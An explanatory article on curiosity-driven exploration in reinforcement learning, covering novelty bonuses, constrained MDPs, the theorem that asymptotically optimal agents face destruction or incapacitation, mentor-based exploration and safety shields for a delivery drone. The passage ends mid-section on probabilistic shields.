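# Curiosity-driven exploration under formal safety verification

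## How curious agents learn and what safety verification checks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Curiosity-driven exploration techniques give the agent a bonus for reaching situations that it has seldom met or cannot yet predict. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to show that a model of a system satisfies a stated property, for instance that a robot never hits a wall. People who build learning robots want both, because a robot has to try new things to learn much, but trying everything would cause damage. But the verification result applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate, and the bonus tends to be largest where the agent has the least data.

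### A drone that learns to deliver parcels

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use a delivery drone to explain the basic setting in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The drone flies over a town divided into a grid, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and some cells contain buildings. The drone's current cell is its *state*. In each state it chooses an *action*, which is to fly north, east, south or west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone chooses north in cell 4A, it moves to 4B with probability p and drifts into a building in 5B with probability 1 − p. After every step the drone receives a number, the *reward*. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues reward the drone for reaching its target and penalize it for collisions, with a small penalty for each step to discourage delay. An *episode* is one delivery attempt, and a *policy* is the agent's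 rule for choosing an action in each state.

The states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If a second drone is in the air, its position has to be part of the state, or the assumption fails. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn from what happens when it acts.

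The drone therefore has to explore. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses the long-standing distinction between undirected and directed exploration. Undirected exploration is random. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the drone usually takes the best action it knows, but with a small probability ε it takes any action at all. This works well enough when almost every action earns some reward, but when the reward comes only after a long and specific sequence of actions, the drone rarely finds it. Random exploration also has a safety problem, because the drone may repeat the same unsafe action many times.

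Curiosity is a form of directed exploration, which uses the agent's record of what it has already seen. Safety results from undirected exploration may not apply to curious agents. Könighofer and colleagues, for example, trained their drone with a standard algorithm and no novelty reward, so their violation counts describe undirected exploration. An agent that seeks out unfamiliar states could commit more violations.

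### Four ways to pay for novelty

The *extrinsic reward* comes with the task. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or expected information. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own past. For example, the drone gets the same extrinsic reward for its hundredth delivery as for its first, but almost no intrinsic reward for looking at the same courtyard a hundredth time.

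The oldest bonus simply counts visits. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

β / √N(s, a)

with β a constant that sets its size. The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error of an estimate shrinks in the same proportion. After 400 flights north from cell 4A, the drone's estimate of p has a margin ten times narrower than after 4 flights. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data are gathered, is *epistemic uncertainty*. The wind itself is another matter. However well the drone knows p, it cannot tell whether its next flight north will drift, and no amount of data changes that (statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty).

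Counting doesn't work when the state is a camera image, because no two images are identical and every count stays near zero. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) instead fit a model that assigns each image a probability ρ, train it on the image once more, and record the new probability ρ′. A large increase means that the image was new to the model. Solving for the count that would explain the increase gives a *pseudo-count*, ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), which replaces N. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

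A second bonus pays for *prediction error*. The agent trains a network to predict the next state and earns more the further the prediction misses. In the version of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the reward is

(η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a compressed description of the state that actually followed, φ̂(s′) is the predicted description and η is a scale factor. The compression is there for a reason. An agent that predicts raw pixels stays curious for ever about leaves in a breeze, since nobody can predict where each leaf will be. So a second network learns to guess, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them, and φ keeps only the features that help with this guess. The leaves drop out. Trained on this reward alone, with no points from the game, an agent crossed a good part of the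 first level of Super Mario Bros.

The repair is only partial, because noise that the agent's own actions set off, such as a television whose remote control it holds, still passes through the filter. A different remedy, *learning progress*, rewards the agent for the drop in prediction error after a training step instead of for the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards in noisy environments, where an agent rewarded for raw error does no better than one acting at random, while a reward for the drop fades on transitions that cannot be learned.

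Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took another way round the noise. They train several prediction models (five in their experiments), each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data, and pay the agent for the spread of their predictions:

(1/k) · Σⱼ ‖fⱼ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fⱼ is the j-th of k models and f̄ is their average. In unfamiliar states, the models' predictions spread widely. Where the outcome is random but familiar, they all converge on the average outcome, so the spread shrinks even though each prediction still misses the actual outcome. The formula does not contain the next state, s′, so the agent can compute the bonus before it acts. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of spread to measure epistemic uncertainty when training a driving agent. The spread is only a proxy for that uncertainty, because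 models that share a blind spot can all make similar wrong predictions.

*Information gain* is the most principled of the four and the hardest to compute. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible models θ of the world, given its history h, and earns the distance by which one observation moves that distribution:

KL( p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A gust that occurs as often as the agent expected barely changes its beliefs, so the agent gets almost no bonus. The exact calculation is intractable for a neural network, so *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses an approximation in which each weight has its own bell curve. The four bonuses are also more closely related than they look. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, information gain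 never exceeds one over the square root of the pseudo-count, so a counting bonus encourages exploration at least as strongly as information gain does.

### How the bonus joins the task reward and fades

The usual recipe is addition. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) writes the reward at each step as

r = e + β·i

with e the extrinsic reward, i the intrinsic one and β a weight that the designer picks. With the weight on e at zero, the agent explores for exploration's sake.

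Bellemare and colleagues used β = 0.05 and added 0.01 to the pseudo-count to avoid dividing by zero. With these values, the bonus is 0.5 at a pseudo-count of zero, about 0.05 at one, and 0.005 at a hundred, after which the task reward determines what the agent does in that state. The bonus fades only in familiar states, so a drone that has thoroughly explored the town centre still gets the full bonus at the edge of town, and exploration has no fixed end date in a large environment. The bonus can also fade too fast. A 2009 theorem by Kolter and Ng, which Bellemare and colleagues cite, shows that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N can lose the guarantee of ever learning a near-optimal policy.

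Some implementations rescale the bonus during training, so its absolute size no longer indicates how much is left to learn. Houthooft and colleagues divide each information gain by a typical value from recent episodes. When the model is nearly complete, all the gains are small, but the ratios may not be. The differences between states disappear, so the bonus no longer draws the agent in any particular direction.

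### Three meanings of "safe"

None of these bonuses contains a term for danger, so a designer who wants to prevent collisions has to add a safety constraint. Researchers use "safe" for at least three different conditions, and a policy can meet some of them while failing others.

The strictest safety requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, regardless of disturbances such as wind. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles at every time step, including while it is learning.

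A looser condition puts a bound on the probability of a violation:

P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode) ≤ δ

The bound is of little use without a time limit. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen if the robot runs for ever. Training has the same problem because it consists of many episodes. If each of 1,000 training flights independently has a 1 per cent risk of a crash, every flight meets a 1 per cent bound, but the chance of completing training without a crash is below one in ten thousand.

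The third condition is a budget. Each step has a cost c, say 1 for every step inside a no-fly zone and 0 elsewhere, and the expected total must stay under a limit d:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

An MDP with such a cost and limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say CMDPs are popular because the cost adds up over time just as the reward does, so existing algorithms can combine the two into one weighted sum.

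A policy can meet a safety limit on average while exceeding it in some runs. *ProSh* (2025) constructs a small CMDP with a limit of 0.5 in which the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Some runs exceed the limit, but the others offset them. Enforcing the limit on every run would forbid one of the two actions. Whether averaging is appropriate depends on what is being limited. It is reasonable for battery charge over many flights, but not for collisions with people.

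Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the budget and the probability bound are not equivalent. Suppose one policy for the drone enters the no-fly zone on 1 flight in 100 and stays there for ten steps. It meets a 1 per cent probability bound, but its expected cost (without discounting) is 0.1, which exceeds a budget of 0.05. Another policy enters the zone for a single step on 1 flight in 20. Its expected cost of 0.05 is within the budget, but its 5 per cent probability of entering the zone breaks the bound. A small enough budget does guarantee the bound, because the probability of entering the zone can never exceed the expected number of steps spent there. A budget of 0.01 steps therefore guarantees a probability of at most 0.01, though it also rules out some policies that meet the probability bound.

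The distinctions between these constraints disappear when the budget is exactly zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means that a violation has probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds on this and criticises the common practice of setting generous positive limits, such as 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Despite its name, the "state constraint" in the survey by Wachi and colleagues is also a budget unless the limit is zero, because it limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

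### Checking a finished policy and enforcing safety at run time

To verify a policy, an engineer supplies a model of the environment, a property and the policy itself. For the drone, the model is the MDP with a number filled in for the wind, and the property might be "the probability of hitting a building within 20 steps is at most 1 per cent". Once the policy is fixed there are no choices left to consider, and the rest is arithmetic. Write x(s, h) for the probability of hitting a building within h steps from cell s. It is 1 for a cell with a building and, when h is 0, it is 0 for every other cell. For longer horizons,

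x(s, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′, h − 1)

where π(s) is the action the policy takes in s and the sum runs over all possible next cells s′. Twenty rounds of this give the collision probability for every starting cell. If p is 0.95 and the policy always flies north through 4A, the drone runs a 5 per cent risk at that one step, and the policy fails.

To verify the stricter property that the drone never collides with anything, the verifier ignores probabilities and checks every series of gusts the model allows. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a series of gusts that drives the drone into a wall. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the corresponding tool is reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could enter within a given time.

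If a policy fails the check, it stays unchanged and the engineer has to train it again. Run-time enforcement works on actions and does not need the policy as an input, so it can be used even when the policy changes from one minute to the next. For each action the drone might take next, the engineer computes the collision probability, assuming the drone behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In the formula, the least dangerous action available replaces the policy's choice π(s). A component such as a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they are executed, then allows an action only if its collision probability is low enough.

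Both methods inherit the model's errors. If the model wrongly lists cell 5B as empty, the verifier approves the flight north from 4A, the shield allows it, and the drone hits the building.

A curious agent must satisfy its safety constraint during learning as well as afterwards. Checking the finished policy can't prevent a drone from crashing on its third training flight. Some work, such as *SB-TRPO*, assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and offers no guarantees about exploration. Mestres and colleagues observe that the common algorithms for expected-cost budgets generally don't guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does require the constraint to hold with probability one even in training. Run-time enforcement can in principle meet that requirement,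 but it needs a trustworthy model from the first flight, before the drone has gathered any data of its own. The novelty bonus then steers the drone towards the cells where it has the least data.

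## Why seeking novelty leads to unsafe states

The simplest way to keep a curious agent out of danger is to subtract a penalty from its reward after every crash, so that it learns to avoid whatever led to the crash. But an agent that learns only from its own experience has to crash before its estimate of the penalty changes. Until then, the only difference it can detect between a dangerous place and a harmless one is how often it has visited each, and the novelty bonus favours the one it has visited less.

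### A penalty teaches only after the agent has paid it

Take a wheeled robot on a flat roof that can drive to either of two places. Its next visit to a place that it has visited N times earns a bonus of

b / √(N + 1)

which is the counting bonus with 1 added to the count. One place is a cell in the middle of the roof, with 99 harmless visits behind it. The other is the edge, where the robot has never been. Each visit to the edge causes a fall with probability 0.1, and a fall costs 10. The robot does not know this. It estimates the cost of a place as the average of what its visits there have cost so far, and it goes wherever the bonus minus the estimated cost is higher.

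With b = 1, another visit to the middle earns a bonus of 1/√100 = 0.1. The first visit to the edge earns 1, the second 0.71 and the tenth 0.32, and the bonus drops to 0.1 only after 99 visits. The robot therefore prefers the edge for up to 99 visits in a row, as long as it does not fall. It will almost certainly fall before then, since the chance of even 44 visits without a fall is 0.9⁴⁴, which is under 1 per cent. A robot that took into account the expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per visit would never go to the edge, because even the first visit would be worth 1 − 1 = 0, compared with 0.1 in the middle.

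A larger penalty doesn't prevent the first fall. Even if the penalty were 1,000, the robot would make the same choices until it fell, because its estimate of the penalty would still be zero. A smaller b doesn't prevent the fall either, because b multiplies both bonuses and doesn't change which is higher.

The two settings lead to different behaviour once the robot has fallen. With b = 1, the robot never returns to the edge after its first fall, whichever visit that fall comes on. With b = 5, it may return. Suppose the first fall comes on visit 20. The average penalty is then 10/20 = 0.5 and the bonus for visit 21 is 5/√21, or about 1.09, so the edge is worth about 0.59. The middle is worth 5/√100 = 0.5, so the robot goes back to the edge. The same happens after a first fall on any visit from the 10th to the 50th. Even if the robot knew the odds of falling, with b = 5 it would still choose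 the edge 11 times in a row, with a 69 per cent chance of falling at least once.

A real robot also has a task, and a small enough b would keep it on that task, but the right size is hard to find. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared agents with and without a prediction-error bonus on Atari video games. The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, but in James Bond the curious agent did worse than one trained on the game's score alone. Their method adjusts the weight during training, so that the task reward counts for more whenever the curious policy earns less of it than a policy trained without curiosity. They tested it on 61 games but did not test safety. If a designer counted falls in the task reward, the robot would still have to fall before the method could reduce its curiosity.

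### Traps and the ergodicity assumption

The example so far assumes that someone puts the robot back on the roof after each fall. If the fall wrecks the robot, it cannot make visit 21 or use its new estimate of the cost. The edge is then a *trap*, a state from which the agent cannot return to where it was, and an agent that enters it loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The robot has a 65 per cent chance of falling within its first ten visits to the edge, and one such fall would end its exploration.

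Most exploration theory assumes that there are no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual assumption, *ergodicity*, which means that any state can be reached from any other with probability one under some policy. The agent can therefore recover from every mistake. R-MAX, a classic exploration algorithm, relies on this assumption. It adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that it does not yet know well. In a world with cliffs, this bonus can send the agent over them. R-MAX then also loses its guarantee of efficient learning, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a cliff has little left to explore.

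Regular resets, like ergodicity, ensure that no mistake is permanent. A video-game agent starts afresh after losing its last life, so the Atari experiments with curiosity contained no permanent traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) explains why theorists need some assumption of this kind. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Any rule that does well in one such world does badly when the two outcomes are swapped.

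### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the ergodicity assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to be sure of doing well in the end. Their agent never gets a reset. It receives observations and rewards between 0 and 1, and its environment may follow any probability law that a computer program could calculate. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect after history h if it follows policy π, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. Let V*(h) be the same quantity for the best possible policy. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment and with probability one,

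V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap goes to zero only on average over time.

This standard is lenient because both values start from the agent's present position, so an agent in a pit meets it by doing as well as possible there. Plaut and colleagues object to the standard for this reason. For Cohen and colleagues, the leniency makes the result more striking, since even this modest goal is dangerous.

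Their theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1 in the long run. This allows maximal reward to come infinitely often, but not to fill nearly all of the period that the agent cares about. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a particular policy, followed for k steps, would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

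Under Theorem 1, for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world without heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation. Theorem 2 is slightly weaker and covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Their destruction may stay possible, but the opportunities become too rare to take up a lasting share of their time.

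The proof rests on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the roof robot drives to the edge 43 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second world could match the real one until the 44th visit to the edge, after which every reward is maximal forever. The robot's history is the same in both worlds. In the second world, whenever the edge is in reach, the robot is one move from a value of 1. But it never makes that move, so its value is the same as in the real world, where the No Heaven assumption keeps it below 1. The gap between the best value and the robot's value therefore never closes in the second world, and the robot is not asymptotically optimal there. The definition requires optimality in every computable world, so the robot must go to the edge a 44th time. The same argument applies to every later visit.

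If each attempt leads to an unsafe state with probability at least ε > 0, the chance that the agent has not reached one after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents rather than random exploration. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have been proven asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information. The third, a Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly draws one hypothesis about the world from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. All three try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. An ε-greedy agent has no such guarantee, because it can miss features of the world that appear only at ever longer intervals. Nobody has proved that a simple counting bonus is asymptotically optimal in so wide a class of environments, so the theorem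 does not cover the roof robot as specified, and the robot's falls follow instead from the earlier calculation.

### How to resist the theorem

The easiest premise to reject is that an agent must be optimal in every computable environment. The proof relies on worlds in which a robot's 44th drive to the edge of a roof brings endless reward, and an engineer building a roof robot can safely ignore them. Cohen and colleagues consider more general agents, which cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The theorem therefore matters less for a machine whose designers already know more about its surroundings.

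The theorem also doesn't specify when the fatal experiment would happen. It concerns an infinite future, and BayesExp and Inq explore less and less often as they learn, so a robot with a ten-year service life might be retired before then.

Incapacitation also need not be bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world loses a great deal if it cannot reach any state of destruction, though they accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot reach one. A fence around the roof would stop the robot from falling and leave it as useful as before. They make a similar point about children, whose parents try to arrange their surroundings so that they can break an arm but not their neck.

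Rejecting the No Heaven assumption achieves less, since the three known agents try everything anyway.

An agent can also give up asymptotic optimality and maximize its expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from action 0. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 from then on. It may miss a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given what pursuing asymptotic optimality leads to.

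### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel kept the exploration bonus and added a constraint that the agent must probably be able to return home. The agent starts at a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy. At a random time T, someone recalls it, perhaps because its fuel is low, and it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

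P(the agent gets back to s₀ from its position at time T) ≥ δ

Here δ is a minimum probability of success. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. In an ergodic world every policy satisfies the constraint for any δ, so it matters only where traps are possible.

A list of forbidden states or actions is not enough to define safety. In a small Markov decision process, the same action in the same state can belong to one policy that is safe at the 0.8 level and to another that is certain to end in a trap, because the danger depends on what the agent does next and how often.

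The definition also requires a single return policy that works across the agent's whole range of beliefs, because a route home could exist in every world the agent considers possible without the agent knowing which route to take. For example, the route might go left in half of those worlds and right in the other half.

The third mistake is to average the possible worlds into one model and check safety there. Suppose a robot does not know whether a door behind it is locked for good, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. In the averaged model, each push on the door succeeds half the time, so enough pushes are practically certain to open it, but the robot actually has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for ever.

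Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of return. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for each transition, and the penalty grows with the agent's uncertainty about that transition. A policy that passes this stricter test is guaranteed to be δ-safe, though the test rejects some safe policies. In their grid experiments, the bound overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two. The agent first computes the best return policy, then looks for the exploration policy with the highest bonus among those that keep the bound above δ. Lack of data therefore both raises the novelty bonus and lowers the safety estimate.

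They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover in a 2 km by 1 km area, using real height data from orbit. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of at most 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The rover's bonus was an estimate of how much each move would reduce its uncertainty about the terrain, which makes this a test of directed exploration. After 15,000 steps, the results were as follows.

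| Required probability of return | Reduction in map uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than all but one of the constrained rovers. The exception, a rover with a 0.98 requirement checked only against the averaged model, did as badly as the unconstrained one. But the rover that learned the most was allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of being unable to return home.

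Unlike the robot on the roof, the rover began with a rough map and could measure the height of distant ground without driving there. Moldovan and Abbeel say that being able to learn about a move before making it is critical for safety. An agent that can learn about the edge only by going there cannot use their method, unless the requirement that it be able to return keeps it away from the edge altogether. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which also uses Martian terrain and starts from a set of states already known to be safe, identifies a further difficulty with requiring a high probability of safety over many steps. Each step beyond known safe ground uses up some of the allowed risk, so the agent becomes very cautious.

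### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

In an online post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen sums up his attitude to safe exploration: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would rather have a person or another trusted party explore on the agent's behalf. Mentee, the agent he proposes with Catt and Hutter, hands control to a mentor whenever it explores. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

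Mentee still uses curiosity to decide when to hand over. It keeps one probability distribution over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it calculates how much it would expect to learn from m steps under the mentor's control. The probability of handing over at the next step is

q = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · IG(m, k)}

where m runs over all lengths of 1 or more, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant. IG(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The weights add up to 1, so q is a proper probability. Including the recent past makes it possible for the mentor to keep control for a whole stretch of m steps, since some lessons take more than one action. The measure of information is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that serves as a novelty reward in other agents. Here a high value calls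 in the mentor and earns no reward.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that its planning horizon stays bounded. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor goes to zero, because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the limit, Mentee's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. Mentee may surpass the mentor, because it does not simply imitate.

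The experiment compared Mentee, BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and the other three agents, and it handed control to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favours Mentee because the traps were the only danger in the grid and its mentor knew where all of them were.

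Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in Mentee's guarantees. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it pursues reward instead of exploring, a wrong belief can still lead it into a trap. The second result does not rule this out because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position, and if Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor could do no better.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst among the plausible worlds and also defers to a mentor. If it is sufficiently pessimistic, the agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event on its own initiative. So if the mentor can be trusted not to cause a given catastrophe, that catastrophe will probably never happen. However, the agent also avoids harmless events that are unprecedented.

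Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards over T steps. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the gap between their totals grows at nearly every step. Their algorithm picks a candidate action for the current state and looks for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action. If even that state is too different, the algorithm asks the mentor for help, whereas a curious agent would get a bonus for being somewhere unfamiliar.

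Plaut and colleagues prove that both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average of each per step goes to zero. Both grow at a rate of roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten, or more than one request for every two steps. The proof also assumes that an action the mentor finds safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

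A mentor could also watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the better solution if the mentor can recognize every danger as it arises, but they doubt that people can always do so in complex environments. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so long and unfamiliar that a person may never carry them out, but may also fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins one.

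### Empowerment, an intrinsic reward for keeping options open

Some intrinsic rewards have nothing to do with novelty. *Empowerment* rewards the agent for being in states where its actions make a difference. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, use the standard definition

Emp(s) = max [ H(s′) − H(s′ | a) ]

where a is a sequence of k actions starting in state s, s′ is the state that follows it, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. The first term is large when the agent can reach many different states. The second subtracts whatever unpredictability remains once the actions are known, so a place where gusts decide the outcome scores badly. Without any noise, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of reachable states. A robot that can reach eight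 places has 3 bits of empowerment. A wrecked robot can reach only one and has none, so a trap is among the worst places to be.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether rewarding empowerment makes an agent more careful. They placed a ball in a 20 × 20 box with a wall across the middle and two tunnels through it. The central tunnel was the shorter route to the goal, but it was narrow, and the ball kept bumping into its sides. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times the empowerment of the current state. As they increased β, the trained agent came to prefer the longer route through the wider tunnel.

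This shows that an intrinsic reward can favour caution, but it is weak evidence about accidents. Hitting a wall did not harm the ball, and Zhao and colleagues treated the narrow tunnel as dangerous because it offered fewer options, which is what empowerment measures. Their other experiment suggests that keeping options open may conflict with stability. An agent rewarded only for empowerment learned to swing a pendulum up and balance it upright. The agent has the most control over what happens next in that position, but a small lapse makes the pendulum fall.

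Empowerment also depends on a model of what the actions do. If the roof robot has never seen a fall, its model may predict as many options at the edge as in the middle of the roof. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on data from random actions with random resets, in simulations where no mistake was permanent.

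## Blocking a curious agent's unsafe actions with a shield

A mentor can veto a dangerous action only if they recognize the danger in time. A shield instead uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions are unsafe and blocks them, so a robot on a roof would not have to fall to learn about the edge. The standard method assumes that the designer supplies this model before training begins, although some shields use a model learned from data.

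### Working backwards from a crash

This example simplifies the town in which Könighofer and colleagues fly their delivery drone. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, everything from row D upwards is open and harmless, and the drone can fly only north or east. Flying north from 2A takes it to 2B and flying east takes it to 3A, but in either case the southwest wind may push it diagonally to 3B.

The designer first states the property that the drone must never enter 5A, 5B or 5C. The designer then drops the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that picks the worst outcome after the drone has chosen its action, so an unlikely gust counts as much as a likely one. This is pessimistic, but the result holds however the wind behaves, and the designer needs no data on how often it blows.

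The algorithm then searches backwards from the building. It marks a cell as dangerous if, whatever the drone does there, the wind can push it into the building or into a cell already marked. The first pass marks 4A and 4B. From 4B, for instance, flying north may end in 5C, and flying east ends in 5B or 5C. The second pass marks 3A. That cell doesn't touch the building, but flying north from it may end in 4B, and flying east ends in 4A or 4B. The third pass marks no new cells, so the search stops. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked cells.

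| Cells | Can the wind force a crash? | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4A, 4B | Yes, in one step | None |
| 3A | Yes, in two steps | None |
| 2A, 3B, 4C | No | North |
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2B, 2C, 3C | No | North or east |

A drone that starts in one of the nine safe cells always has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another safe cell. It can therefore explore indefinitely without hitting the building.

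The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, but models grow quickly. Adding a second drone to the same twelve cells gives 144 combinations of positions. Some properties also enlarge the model. To enforce "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", the designer adds a clock to the state and treats running out of time as a crash. A requirement with no deadline, such as "the drone eventually delivers", is harder to enforce because no finite flight can violate it. A shield can only keep the drone out of states from which delivery is impossible, such as one with too little battery left.

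### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent picks one. In 2A, the list contains only north. The learning algorithm still chooses among the safe actions, but not every algorithm can accept such a list. In *post-shielding*, the agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

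Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, but someone has to choose what replaces an unsafe action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the safest action available, the safe action that the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking. Replacing actions can also mislead the learner. If the drone proposes east in 2A, the shield sends it north, and the algorithm records the resulting reward under east, the drone learns something false about flying east. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend recording the reward under the action that the shield executed.

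Shielding can speed up learning as well as prevent accidents. In one demonstration, a pre-shield kept a learning drone away from a second drone that might try to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, and it learned to deliver in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed, because it only had to learn the delivery.

### Shields that accept a small risk

The worst-case method fails when no action is safe against every possible event. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, keep the probabilities instead. For each action a in state s, they compute val(s, a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The lowest val among all the actions available in s is optval(s). The shield allows a if

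δ · val(s, a) ≤ optval(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

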